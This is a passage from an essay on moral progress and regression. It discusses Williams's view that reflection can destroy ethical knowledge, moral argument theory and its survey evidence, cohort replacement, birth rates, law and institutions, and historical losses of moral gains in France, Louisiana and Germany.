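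The two claims are still connected. People who want to reverse a change but can't justify doing so have to lie about the facts, silence those who know better or invent a new excuse. Each of these takes effort, and is harder where newspapers are free and doctors can check the census. So, other things being equal, a change that removed an error should last longer than a change of fashion. How much longer depends on how many people still know what the error was, and on whether knowing it affects what they do.

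### When reflection destroys knowledge

Bernard Williams thinks people can't return at will to some older moral outlooks, but he doesn't think this is because they have discovered the moral truth. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he says we know, or should know, that there is no going back to the ways earlier societies justified hierarchy. Once people suspect that their ancestors believed in the divine right of kings because kings had the power to make them believe it, they can't just resume the belief.

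Williams thinks that many things can make people less reflective, but that they can't consciously return themselves to an unreflective state. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains that social forces may restore an outlook that reflection had destroyed, but only if they also stop people from thinking hard about what they are doing.

He also holds that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. He means knowledge that uses what he calls thick ethical concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Moore's example is infidelity. To accuse a man of infidelity is to condemn him, but the accusation is mistaken if he never broke any agreement. Suppose a woman lives in a village where people know which acts are dishonourable, and she says, correctly, that her cousin dishonoured himself by breaking an oath. Later she comes to believe that the code of honour mainly serves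 to keep women at home, and she can no longer call anything dishonourable. She still believes her cousin broke his oath, but she has lost the ability to make judgements of that kind, including the true ones.

Many philosophers find this paradoxical. If the woman once knew that her cousin had dishonoured himself, then it was true, so it seems she should still be able to say it. Moore once argued against Williams's doctrine, but has since defended it against the charge of incoherence in *More on Williams on ethical knowledge and reflection* (2023). He compares the lost knowledge to a thought about what day it is. On Tuesday anyone can correctly think "Today is Tuesday." On Wednesday nobody can have that thought any more, although everyone can see that it was true. The comparison shows how knowledge could become unavailable without having been false. But on Wednesday one can say "Yesterday was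 Tuesday", which preserves the information. If the woman can still say that her cousin broke a promise on which his family relied, she may have lost less than Williams supposes.

Williams distinguishes this from the way reflection can destroy a skill. A tightrope walker who starts thinking about her feet may fall, but her thoughts don't imply that she ought to walk differently. People who reflect on their code of honour may conclude that they should live differently. Unlike the tightrope walker, who wants her old ease back, the woman in the village may not want to recover her old certainty.

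If Williams is right, a change can be impossible to undo consciously and still be partly a loss. He thinks that people who lose ethical knowledge may gain understanding, along with knowledge of history and human nature. He says that trying to recover the old knowledge by suppressing reflection would be disastrous, and compares it to killing one's children to recover the life one had before they were born. Taylor similarly concedes that people who learn that their own culture is one among many may be unhappier afterwards, and may lose something valuable that only the unreflecting have, even though they understand the human condition better. So a change is not necessarily progress just because nobody can consciously undo it.

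### Stories that flatter their tellers

Amy Allen, in *The End of Progress* (2016), objects to how Habermas and Honneth use history. They present the development of modern Europe as a learning process, which lends authority to modern European values. But only someone who already holds those values would see the history as learning. The story therefore flatters the people who tell it, and Europeans told similar stories to justify colonial rule, casting themselves as teachers and the colonised as backward pupils. Allen accepts progress as a goal, but objects to treating it as an established fact about how "we" came to be what we are.

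Her charge mostly doesn't apply to Taylor's argument about particular changes, because that argument requires him to name an error, and Jarvis's findings about the census would be just as sound if nobody found them flattering. It applies more to his larger story, in which he suggests that the great religions, and later liberalism and socialism, repeatedly drew people towards greater respect for individuals. He acknowledges the danger of ethnocentrism and admits that conquest sometimes explains the spread of these doctrines, as it did with liberalism in the colonies.

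Rahel Jaeggi's account of progress as learning from experience is meant to avoid this flattery. In *Précis*, Jaeggi (2025) explains that societies learn by solving problems, and regress when their learning is blocked or reversed. Someone who woke up able to fly, she remarks, wouldn't have made progress in flying. Her main example is a farming society hit by drought. The lack of food is a first-order problem. If droughts keep coming and the society still builds no granaries, the second-order problem is that something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. Progress and regression occur at this second level. Since no destination is fixed in advance, societies can progress along different paths, and those on one path need not be behind those on another.

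Jaeggi's account implies that a society could regress before it gave up any moral belief. For example, a country might still condemn forced labour but close the newspapers and unions that report it. Its people's moral beliefs would be unchanged, but the country would be less able to find out that it was failing by its own standards.

Sauer objects that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. The Nazi officials at the 1942 Wannsee Conference used what they had learned to solve the "problem" of how to murder millions of people, so learning isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because things get better when a state bans thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, or allows gay couples to marry, whether or not anyone has become better at solving problems. Jaeggi could answer that the officials at Wannsee were deluded, and that genuine learning removes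 delusions.

That answer invites an objection that Fuerstein (2025) raises in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*. To call a change learning, and not just the acquisition of new beliefs, we need some standard of truth or validity that doesn't depend on the process that produced the change. Supporters of Donald Trump or of the German party AfD would say that experience has taught them to oppose immigration. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong and have unlearned something, but he says that to explain why, he would have to point to their moral and factual mistakes, not to how they arrived at them. This seems right, and it applies to anyone who says a society has unlearned a moral insight. People on both sides of a political conflict can describe their own change as learning and the other side's as forgetting.

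Fuerstein prefers a standard from John Dewey. Roughly, a society makes progress when its members become more satisfied with the social order after informed and sympathetic reflection in which everyone counts equally. He admits that this standard builds in liberal values and will tend to rank Western countries higher. He notes that only one of the ten best-placed countries on the United Nations index of gender inequality is outside the West. He calls this a weak form of hegemony and suspects that any theory that clearly identifies progress within a society will also rank societies against each other.

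Sauer isn't worried by such rankings. He points out that adults read better than second graders, and that saying so doesn't justify invading the children's school. He is right that a flattering story can be true, but people who enjoy a story have less motive to check it. Europeans who told stories about their own moral education often left out what they were doing in their colonies at the time.

### People who never went through the learning

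Pete can't easily go back to thinking that the eldest child deserves more, because he remembers believing it and how he came to realize it was wrong. His children won't have that memory. They may learn from him not to bully their siblings, but they will learn it as a rule. A society has this difficulty on a much larger scale, because no one lives through all of its moral education, and everyone who took part in a given step eventually dies.

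Kant was aware that moral development has to pass from one generation to another. *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development* explains that he thought people are driven to use their reason, partly by conflict with one another, and so make uneven progress in science, politics, morality and religion. In an essay of 1784 he imagined a long series of generations, each handing on its enlightenment to the next. But a verdict such as "slavery is wrong" is easier to hand on than the reasons for it, and the experience of having believed the opposite and found it false can hardly be handed on at all.

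Suppose that everyone starts out knowing the reasons for abolition, but that only people who know them can teach them, and the share who know them falls by a fifth with each generation. After five generations, only about a third of the population would know the reasons, even if everyone still accepted the verdict. The rest, like Doyle's shopper in the meat aisle, would remember that something was wrong but not why.

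Real societies do better than this, because people can work reasons out again. Pythagoras's theorem took a long time to prove, but a schoolgirl can follow the proof in an afternoon. Errors of fact are similar, since anyone can look up what was wrong with the census of 1840. This is an important advantage of Taylor's kind of gain over a mere change of taste. A lost reason can be as good as ever when someone finds it again, whereas a pianist who has lost her technique can't recover it by reading about it.

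But few people look up the answer to an argument they have never heard. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that a true opinion which nobody contests becomes a dead dogma, held without any understanding of its grounds. A woman who has always known that slavery is wrong, but has never met an intelligent defence of it, may have no answer to statistics suggesting that a certain group of migrants is better off under compulsory labour. Her great-great-grandmother would have asked who collected the figures, because she had practice arguing about John C. Calhoun's defence of slavery.

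Children also have to learn to care. If Ryle was right that knowing right from wrong includes having been taught to care, a society can't store all of this knowledge in books, because a book can describe other people's concern without producing any in the reader. According to Moore, Williams similarly thought that no amount of argument could bring someone to a sympathetic concern for other people, and that a suitable upbringing was more likely to do it. Every generation needs that upbringing, however much earlier generations understood.

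Williams also thinks that ethical conviction depends on what he calls confidence, which is mainly a social condition. Institutions, upbringing and public discussion can support it or fail to. A few people may keep their confidence after their society has lost it, but they will hold their convictions more self-consciously. So a society could gradually lose an insight that nobody had refuted, because fewer people felt sure enough of it to object when others ignored it.

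Parents naturally try to pass on their values, and Williams considers this part of having values at all. He would leave more distant generations mainly the habit of reflection and the practice of free inquiry. These help people keep moral insights as well as revise them, because people who can inquire freely have a chance of rediscovering what their ancestors knew.

Habermas's and Taylor's arguments concern people who have had an insight and could go back only by suppressing it or returning to an old error. The arguments have much less force when the people going back never had the insight. If a descendant of one of Jarvis's readers believes a new set of bogus figures, he is making a mistake his ancestor could have pointed out. But he isn't repressing anything, and as far as he can tell, he has learned something.

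## What holds a society's moral gains in place?

A society might keep a moral gain even after losing the reasons for it. A woman who couldn't say what was wrong with Calhoun's statistics still lives among people who would be appalled if she bought a slave, and under a law that would send her to prison for it. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several mechanisms that might stop a society from slipping back. Some may favour good values, but others would hold almost any value in place.

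### Arguments that work on more people

The researchers Pontus Strimling and Kimmo Eriksson think that some moral opinions spread because more people are open to the arguments for them than to the arguments against them. Their moral argument theory builds on research finding that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. Support for same-sex marriage has a large advantage because supporters usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents usually appeal to authority and purity.

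Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the theory as a simple model. "Liberals" in the model respond only to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and "conservatives" respond equally to every kind. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* the opinion's overall support. In each period, a person has a probability *d* of hearing an argument from a random member of the population. If the two disagree, the listener switches sides with probability *s*. The exception is that liberals give up the advantaged opinion with a probability of only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. This gives two equations:

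- change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]
- change in *c* = *ds*(*p* − *c*)

Suppose a town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports same-sex marriage. Everyone hears one argument, *s* is 10 per cent and *a* is 0.6. Of the 500 liberal opponents, 250 hear a supporter and 25 of them change their minds. Of the 500 liberal supporters, 250 hear an opponent but only 10 change their minds. The liberals gain 15 supporters, while 25 conservatives switch in each direction, which leaves their total unchanged. In the next round, conservatives meet slightly more supporters than opponents, so they also begin to shift towards support.

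The model also implies that a lost gain would tend to come back. If liberals and conservatives support the opinion equally, liberal support grows by *ds* × *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), which is positive whether *p* is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. So if ten years of propaganda halved support for same-sex marriage and then stopped, ordinary conversation would start to restore that support. Support would not recover if nobody still held the opinion, or if nobody dared to voice it. Strimling says in Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg’s Climate Activism Effective?* that effective arguments are not enough and that people also have to be discussing the question. In a society without liberals, *a* would make no difference and support would stay where it was.

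### How well does the model fit?

The first large test used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) reports that opinion moved in the liberal direction on 58 of 74 moral issues, and that differences in argument advantage accounted for about half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Souza then tested the theory in Brazil, which is poorer and more religious, and found the same pattern.

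The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies. To measure argument advantage, Strimling and his colleagues asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well arguments of each kind could support each side of an issue. The Americans and Greeks gave nearly identical answers. Across all 33 issues, the correlation between an opinion's argument advantage and its change in popularity was 0.63, which corresponds to about 40 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.87 in one of the two sets of issues the researchers had chosen in advance and 0.54 in the other. Attitudes to homosexuality changed fastest, with the odds that someone would call it justifiable nearly doubling every ten years.

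Some of the model's wrong predictions matter more for moral progress than its overall fit does. People in both countries thought that harm, fairness and liberty favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration made people worry about its social and economic effects, which their model leaves out. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose modestly in the 35 countries with data, by about 15 per cent in the odds per decade, although the arguments are clearly against it. If these figures are right, a society can get worse on an issue even when the more persuasive arguments are on the better side.

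The theory has also forecast changes in opinion well. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used American data up to 2010 to forecast opinion on 63 issues in 2018. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a forecast that extended past trends and 6.7 for one that assumed no change. This was a test on past data, and the measures of argument advantage came from surveys done after 2010, so perhaps fairness comes to sound like the natural argument for a view once that view is winning. People who hold an opinion and people who reject it give it about the same argument advantage, as do the young and the old, which is some evidence against this. But nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

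An experiment supports the theory's main psychological assumption. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 people for their opinions on nine issues before and after reading a short argument. One argument for same-sex marriage was that the alternative is discrimination, and another was that stable relationships make for a stable society. As the researchers predicted, arguments about harm and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity worked on conservatives. The experiment measured opinions straight after the argument, so it doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

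Strimling calls this asymmetry a "built-in moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Whether it tilts towards good values depends on how much of morality harm, fairness and liberty cover. Someone who thinks that loyalty to parents is a serious duty will see part of the same trend as a loss. Arguments about harm can also be persuasive but false, such as Calhoun's argument that freedom drove black people mad. Argument advantage therefore favours some values over others because of the kind of argument people give for them, whether or not the argument is sound.

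### Do reasons make a gain last?

Many philosophers think that moral gains last longer when people reach them by reasoning. Bodlović and Kudlek (2024), in *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, give an example that makes this plausible. John believes that stealing is wrong because Theresa, whose moral judgement is good, told him so. If he later hears that her judgement about stealing has become unreliable, he loses his justification. If he had understood for himself what is wrong with stealing, the news would have made no difference, and he could also have worked out what to think about a company that fences off public land.

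Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell make a similar claim about societies in *A Better Ape* (2022). They think people often improve their moral beliefs by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. For instance, a man who learns that women do well in demanding jobs may see that he has no good reason to prefer male applicants. Kumar and Campbell expect this kind of progress to last longer than progress that comes from fashion or from copying prestigious people, because people who change their minds this way appreciate the reasons for their new beliefs.

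Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. Much of Kumar and Campbell's psychological evidence comes from experiments in which people judge two ways of sacrificing one person to save five. The order of the cases affects people's judgements, and Kumar and Campbell think this is because people try to be consistent. But there are other explanations, and in one of the main studies the shift was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is much smaller than the change from believing that slavery is just to believing that it is unjust.

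Small shifts could add up over years if people reasoned about an issue often and each shift lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people to see whether the beliefs they changed through reasoning stay changed. So the claim that reasoned progress is more durable is plausible but untested.

The historical evidence has other problems. If more people learned the facts about slavery during some period and more people came to oppose it, these may not have been the same people. Even if they were, some may have turned against slavery before reading about it, or a better education may have led them to do both. Historians can't survey them to find out. Rehren and Blunden conclude that the existing evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind about the power of reasoning, not that reasoning is powerless.

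Moral argument theory avoids some of these difficulties, because it compares many issues in the same societies. Rising education alone wouldn't explain why attitudes to homosexuality changed so much faster than attitudes to divorce. But the theory's success doesn't show that people changed their minds by reasoning. A man who hears that his neighbour couldn't visit a dying partner in hospital may support same-sex marriage out of sympathy, without noticing any inconsistency in his views. Rehren and Blunden cite research suggesting that contact between social groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by giving people information. Someone who changed his mind only because everyone at work had may well change it back if they do.

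### Waiting for the old to die

Public opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Suppose a country's adults belong to five equally large cohorts, each covering fifteen years of births. Support for some reform is 20 per cent in the oldest cohort, 35, 50 and 65 per cent in the next three, and 80 per cent in the youngest, so average support is 50 per cent. Every fifteen years the oldest cohort dies and a new one reaches adulthood with 80 per cent support. The average rises to 62 per cent, then to 71, 77 and finally 80.

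This process makes average opinion lag behind the views of new cohorts. If every new cohort after that arrived with only 40 per cent support, the average would drop by just eight points every fifteen years and take seventy-five years to reach 40. The delay would give defenders of the reform time to respond, but it could also stop them from noticing the danger, because overall support can reach a record high just as the young are starting to turn away. In the original country, if the next cohort arrived with 60 per cent support instead of 80, the average would still rise from 50 to 58 per cent, because the new cohort would replace one with only 20 per cent support.

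How much cohort replacement matters depends on how often adults change their views for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, using 183 attitudes and behaviours of Americans interviewed three times over four years. If people update their views, someone who changes their answer in the second interview should tend to keep the new one in the third. If people have settled dispositions, the new answer probably reflects a passing mood or a slip, and the third should drift back towards their usual one. The results fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change did occur, and was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

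This seems to conflict with Jansson and Strimling, who say that moral opinion in the United States has changed too quickly for differences between generations to explain it. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because gay rights was a prominent issue and many adults may have changed their minds about it, while on less prominent issues most of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones. The sociologist James Davis described American opinion in the Reagan years as conservative weather in a liberalising climate. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) applies Davis's idea to 283 survey variables, separating change between birth cohorts from change within them.

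Adults may keep their views partly because they regard them as moral. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe research which found that the more people see an attitude as a matter of right and wrong, the better they resist both group pressure and persuasive arguments. This resistance protects the belief that it is a sin for black and white people to marry just as well as it protects a horror of torture. Cohort replacement also preserves whatever people learned when they were young, good or bad.

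### Who has the children?

The replacement of older generations by younger ones helps a moral gain only if the young accept it, and many of them learn their values from their parents. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argues that strict religious groups will grow because they have more children than everyone else and keep most of them in the faith. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today.

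The economist Robin Hanson worries more generally about what he calls cultural drift. He argues that the world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today it has a few very large cultures, which are rich and safe enough to survive harmful customs for a long time, and their values change quickly for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. Hanson sees low birth rates as the clearest symptom. If he is right, today's liberal values may last only until groups with more children outnumber the people who hold them.

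Hanson also doubts that these values came from moral learning. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues for a simpler explanation that he thinks fits better, which is that societies' values change in predictable ways as they get richer. He thinks wealth affects whole societies differently from individuals. For example, people in rich countries have far fewer children than people in poor ones, but within a country the rich have about as many as the poor. If tolerant values depend on wealth, a long depression could undermine them even if nobody found a flaw in the arguments for tolerance.

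The argument from birth rates depends heavily on how many children keep their parents' views. Suppose a strict group makes up 5 per cent of a population and doubles every generation, while everyone else just replaces themselves. If no children leave, the group will be about 63 per cent of the population after five generations. If 15 per cent of each generation leave, it will be about 37 per cent. If half leave, the group will not grow, and its share will slowly fall because those who leave join the rest of the population.

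Many children leave their parents' religion. In the General Social Survey, the share of American adults with no religion rose from about 5 per cent in the early 1970s to more than a quarter by about 2020, and most of these people must have had parents who had one. Birth rates still have some effect. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, found that Americans from larger families are more conservative about abortion and same-sex marriage, so differences in family size make the country more conservative on these issues than it would otherwise be. Yet support for same-sex marriage rose steeply. Persuasion has so far had more effect than birth rates on this issue, though it may not in small communities that limit their children's contact with outsiders.

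Selection by birth rate favours values that go with having many children and keeping them in the group, whatever else those values involve. The growing groups therefore don't necessarily have worse values. The Amish, for example, are pacifists and look after their old people at home.

### What schools pass on

In *Another Brick in the Wall?*, Rehren and Sauer (2022) argue that moral education often does more to keep a society's morality stable than to change it, and that any change it does bring is not necessarily for the better. They treat moral education as a form of social learning, which they study partly by computer simulation.

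Copying alone changes little, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 70 per cent of teachers think it wrong to hit children, and each pupil adopts the view of one teacher at random. About 70 per cent of pupils will then think it wrong, and if some of them become teachers, the next generation will be much the same. Copying doesn't favour the better view, because the same process would preserve a 70 per cent majority who thought that children need hitting.

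Opinion can shift only if pupils copy selectively. Researchers on social learning use the term *content bias* for people's tendency to adopt some ideas more readily because of their content, and *prestige bias* for their tendency to copy those they admire. If considerations of harm and fairness make an opinion easier to accept, content bias would favour some moral gains. Prestige bias is less dependable because its effect depends on whom people admire. Pupils may come to oppose hitting if the teacher they most admire does, but they may not if the most admired adult in town is a boxer who hits his sons.

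*College and the “Culture War”* reports that higher education changes students' moral concerns, and that this effect doesn't just reflect who goes to university and is comparable in size to that of a religious adolescence. The study also found that university education made students more inclined to see morality as absolute. Graduates may therefore hold their new views more firmly than their old ones, which would help preserve a moral gain but also make a mistake harder to correct.

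Control of the schools therefore matters. A government that replaced the teachers and textbooks could use the same process to spread its own values. In the five-cohort country, the average adult would hardly have changed by the time the first new pupils left school. Where schools are free to differ, no single government can redirect them all, but some may go on teaching things the rest of society has rightly given up.

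### Rights, laws and the people who rely on them

A moral gain may also last because people have an interest in keeping it. Once women can vote, for example, a politician who wants to take that right away has to win an election in which women vote. Paul Pierson described a similar effect in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted to cut social programmes, but often cut less than they had hoped, partly because pensioners and others who had come to depend on the programmes defended them.

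People can best defend a right when the right itself gives them more power, as the vote and the right to form a union do. Hens can't campaign against the repeal of a law that gives them more room in their cages, so they have to rely on people who care about them. Prisoners, small children and people not yet born are in a similar position. Reforms that help these groups may be great moral progress and still be among the easiest to undo.

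Bad institutions also have beneficiaries who defend them. Britain's slaveholders resisted abolition for decades, and when Parliament passed abolition in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate them and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The only advantage of good institutions may be that they tend to benefit more people. This helps where numbers count, as in a fair election, but a few rich planters may be better organised than a much larger group of people who each have a little to lose.

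Law also works through what people expect of each other. Imagine a restaurant owner in the American South in 1960 who is willing to serve black customers but fears that white customers would go elsewhere. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required his competitors to serve black customers too, so he no longer had to fear losing white customers to other restaurants. After a few years, his white customers would expect to share the room, and a restaurant that turned black people away would stand out. By then, restaurants might keep serving black customers even if enforcement became lax.

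Some evidence suggests that a legal ruling can change what people think others believe before it changes their own convictions. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court established a national right to same-sex marriage in 2015. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes hadn't shifted. This could protect a gain for a while, because people often go along with what they take to be the general view. It could also mean that the gain depends on the law, and a later ruling the other way might change perceptions just as quickly.

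Law can hold cruel expectations in place just as well as good ones, and segregation relied on this. Before 1964, laws in many Southern towns stopped willing owners from serving black and white customers together, which made it hard for anyone to find out that integration would work.

### Do institutions press towards improvement?

Sauer is more optimistic. In *Moral Teleology* he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, and that moral progress happens mainly in institutions rather than in individual minds. Each generation inherits norms and institutions from the last, and he thinks good arrangements are more likely to get through the filters that determine what is passed on, so a society builds up moral capital over time much as it builds up knowledge.

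Moral gains come from several processes. Growing societies have reason to cooperate with more people and to treat them more fairly. Scientific discoveries discredit prejudices about supposed differences between groups. People who experiment with new ways of living show others that an oppressive norm was never necessary. If suitable institutions preserve these gains, later generations can benefit from them without repeating the struggle. For example, a woman who enrols at a university today doesn't have to establish that women can study medicine.

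Sauer takes his motto from a line that Ralph Waldo Emerson quoted, to the effect that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. Emerson thought that if a law is too savage, juries will refuse to convict. English juries did sometimes undervalue stolen goods to save a thief from the gallows. But an institution can be cruel without being mismanaged. Slavery lasted for thousands of years and often served the slaveholders well. People with the power to change an institution tend to do so when it stops working for them. This removes injustice only if the victims, or those who sympathise with them, have some of that power.

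The claim that growth leads to moral improvement has a similar limit. As Rome grew from a town into an empire, it brought home slaves from its wars. Sauer could reply that growth leads to improvement only when a society has the right institutions to channel it, and he does say that the mechanisms must be combined with suitable institutions. This makes his theory more plausible but less reassuring, because if growth needs the right institutions to produce progress, a society that loses them also loses the pressure to improve.

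Sauer expects that there will always be episodes of decline and reaction, and he doesn't guarantee that justice will prevail. But he considers the general case for moral decline weak, since people have complained for thousands of years that the young are ruining everything, and many real improvements involve some step backwards. Even if he is right about the long run, a bias towards improvement is compatible with the loss of any particular gain, just as a casino that profits on average still loses money on some evenings. A favourable average is also little comfort to people who live through a bad century.

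The proposed mechanisms differ a good deal in how far they favour good values.

| Mechanism | What it preserves | What would defeat it | Does it favour good values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | Opinions with better support from harm, fairness and liberty | Censorship, silence, or new worries that outweigh the arguments | Partly, but a persuasive argument can be false |
| Understanding the reasons | Beliefs that people can defend for themselves | Handing on verdicts without reasons | Yes, if the reasons are good, but nobody has shown that it makes beliefs last |
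| Settled convictions and cohort replacement | Whatever people learned when young | New cohorts that learn something else | No |
| Differences in birth rates | Values of groups that have many children and keep them | Children leaving, or birth rates converging | No |
| Prosperity | Values that people tend to adopt as their societies get richer | Long economic decline | Only if those values are good |
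| Moral education | Mostly what teachers already believe | A change in who controls the schools | Not by itself |
| Interests of beneficiaries | Rights and privileges whose holders can defend them | Beneficiaries losing their power | Slightly, where numbers count |
| Law and expectations | Conduct that people expect of each other | Repeal, or a visible failure to enforce the law | No |
| Sauer's cultural filters | Norms and institutions that work well enough to be worth passing on | Losing the institutions that store and channel gains | Yes, according to Sauer, but perhaps only where victims have some power |

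## When have societies lost moral gains, and why?

Societies sometimes lose moral gains despite laws, schools and settled convictions that support them. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. Buchanan and Powell's chapter "Naturalizing Moral Regression" gives the most developed theory of how such losses happen. They focus mainly on inclusive morality, which gives moral standing to people outside one's own group. Its opposite, exclusivist morality, treats outsiders with indifference or hostility.

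### Inclusion as a luxury good

Some water fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it makes sense only where predators are common. Buchanan and Powell think that hostility to outsiders evolved in a similar way. It protected prehistoric groups from raiders and unfamiliar diseases, but it also lost them trade, marriages and allies. Humans therefore inherited a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, and signs of danger push them towards exclusion by degrees.

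Buchanan and Powell draw three hypotheses from this.

1. Inclusive morality is a luxury good. It is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the disease, scarcity and violence of prehistoric life.
2. Gains in inclusiveness can erode if these conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have.
3. Normal biases and unreliable sources of information can produce this belief when it is false, especially if powerful people benefit from spreading it.

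On this account, people are quick to raise false alarms about strangers because trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while fearing a harmless one only meant a missed chance to trade. People therefore tend to generalise from one violent outsider to the whole group, but not from one kind outsider. Propagandists exploit this when they compare people to rats or bacilli. Buchanan and Powell add that dehumanising language is indirect evidence that the audience holds some inclusive morality, since nobody would need to call people vermin if the audience already felt free to kill human beings.

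So they predict that fear of outsiders, justified or not, will tend to come before a loss of inclusiveness, and that the people who promote that loss will talk about disease, scarcity and freeloading. They don't predict that safe societies will automatically be inclusive.

Some of their evidence compares different societies. People are more xenophobic, on average, where infectious disease is more common. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger, who can accept or leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets tend to propose fairer divisions. But countries with a lot of disease are often poor and badly governed, and neither finding shows that people become less inclusive when danger increases. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* describes the evolutionary part of the account as speculation.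 Cases in which a single society made a moral gain and then lost it are a better test.

### Slavery in the French colonies

The National Convention abolished slavery in all French colonies on 4 February 1794. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had risen in 1791, and a French commissioner had declared them free in 1793, partly to win their help against Spain and Britain. In May 1802, under Napoleon Bonaparte's government, the legislature voted 211 to 63 to reopen the slave trade and keep slavery in Martinique, which Britain had captured before abolition could take effect there. In Guadeloupe, where abolition had taken effect, French soldiers restored slavery by force. Thousands of people died in the fighting, including Louis Delgrès, an officer who, with several hundred followers, blew up their position when they could no longer hold it.

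The timing fits poorly with Buchanan and Powell's account. France abolished slavery during the Terror, while it was at war with much of Europe, and restored it within weeks of making peace with Britain. Peace made the restoration easier because French troops could cross the Atlantic without meeting the British navy. Planters spread fear with stories of massacres in Saint-Domingue, but they also wanted their workers back, and would have wanted them back even if nobody had been afraid.

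The loss was clearly in institutions and conduct. Bonaparte overpowered the people who lost their freedom and didn't try to persuade them. It is less clear that many people in France stopped believing slavery was wrong. The French abolitionists had been a small group, and the Convention had acted partly out of military need, so the law of 1794 may have gone well beyond what most people believed.

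### Louisiana's voters

In 1867 Congress required the defeated Southern states to let Black men vote, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited denying anyone the vote because of race. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. Two years later a new state constitution required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been entitled to vote before 1867, nearly all of whom were white. The number of registered Black voters fell to 5,320 by 1900 and to 1,342 by 1904, about 99 per cent fewer than in 1896.

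Even this understates the loss, because registered men couldn't always vote safely or have their votes counted. At Colfax in 1873, a white militia killed dozens of Black men, many after they had surrendered, in a dispute over who had won an election.

White politicians warned constantly of "Negro domination", which is the sort of rhetoric Buchanan and Powell would expect. But the Democrats who ran Louisiana also had a simpler motive, which was to stay in power. In 1896 an alliance of Republicans and Populists, supported by both Black and poor white voters, had nearly beaten them, and might have won an honest count. The wish to stay in power is enough to explain why politicians would disenfranchise people who vote against them, without assuming an evolved fear of outsiders.

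Most white Louisianans had probably never believed that Black men should vote, so they had no such belief to lose. Northern Republicans are a better example of moral regress. They had written the Fifteenth Amendment and sent troops to enforce it, but they largely gave up after a bill to protect Southern voters failed in the Senate in 1891. The amendment stayed in the Constitution, and many of them would presumably still have said it was right, but they had lost the motive to act on it.

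### Germany

Jews had equal legal rights throughout Germany from 1871. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing them from public jobs, in 1935 it took away their citizenship, and during the Second World War it murdered about six million Jews from across Europe.

Here the timing fits Buchanan and Powell's account much better. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when millions were out of work. Buchanan and Powell also emphasise the Nazi belief that nations are in a struggle for survival and must control all the resources they need. People who believe this think they live in something like the dangerous prehistoric world, and by starting wars they make the belief partly true. But the Depression also hit Sweden, Britain and the United States, and none of them became a dictatorship, so economic fear may have been necessary for Hitler's rise but was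 not enough.

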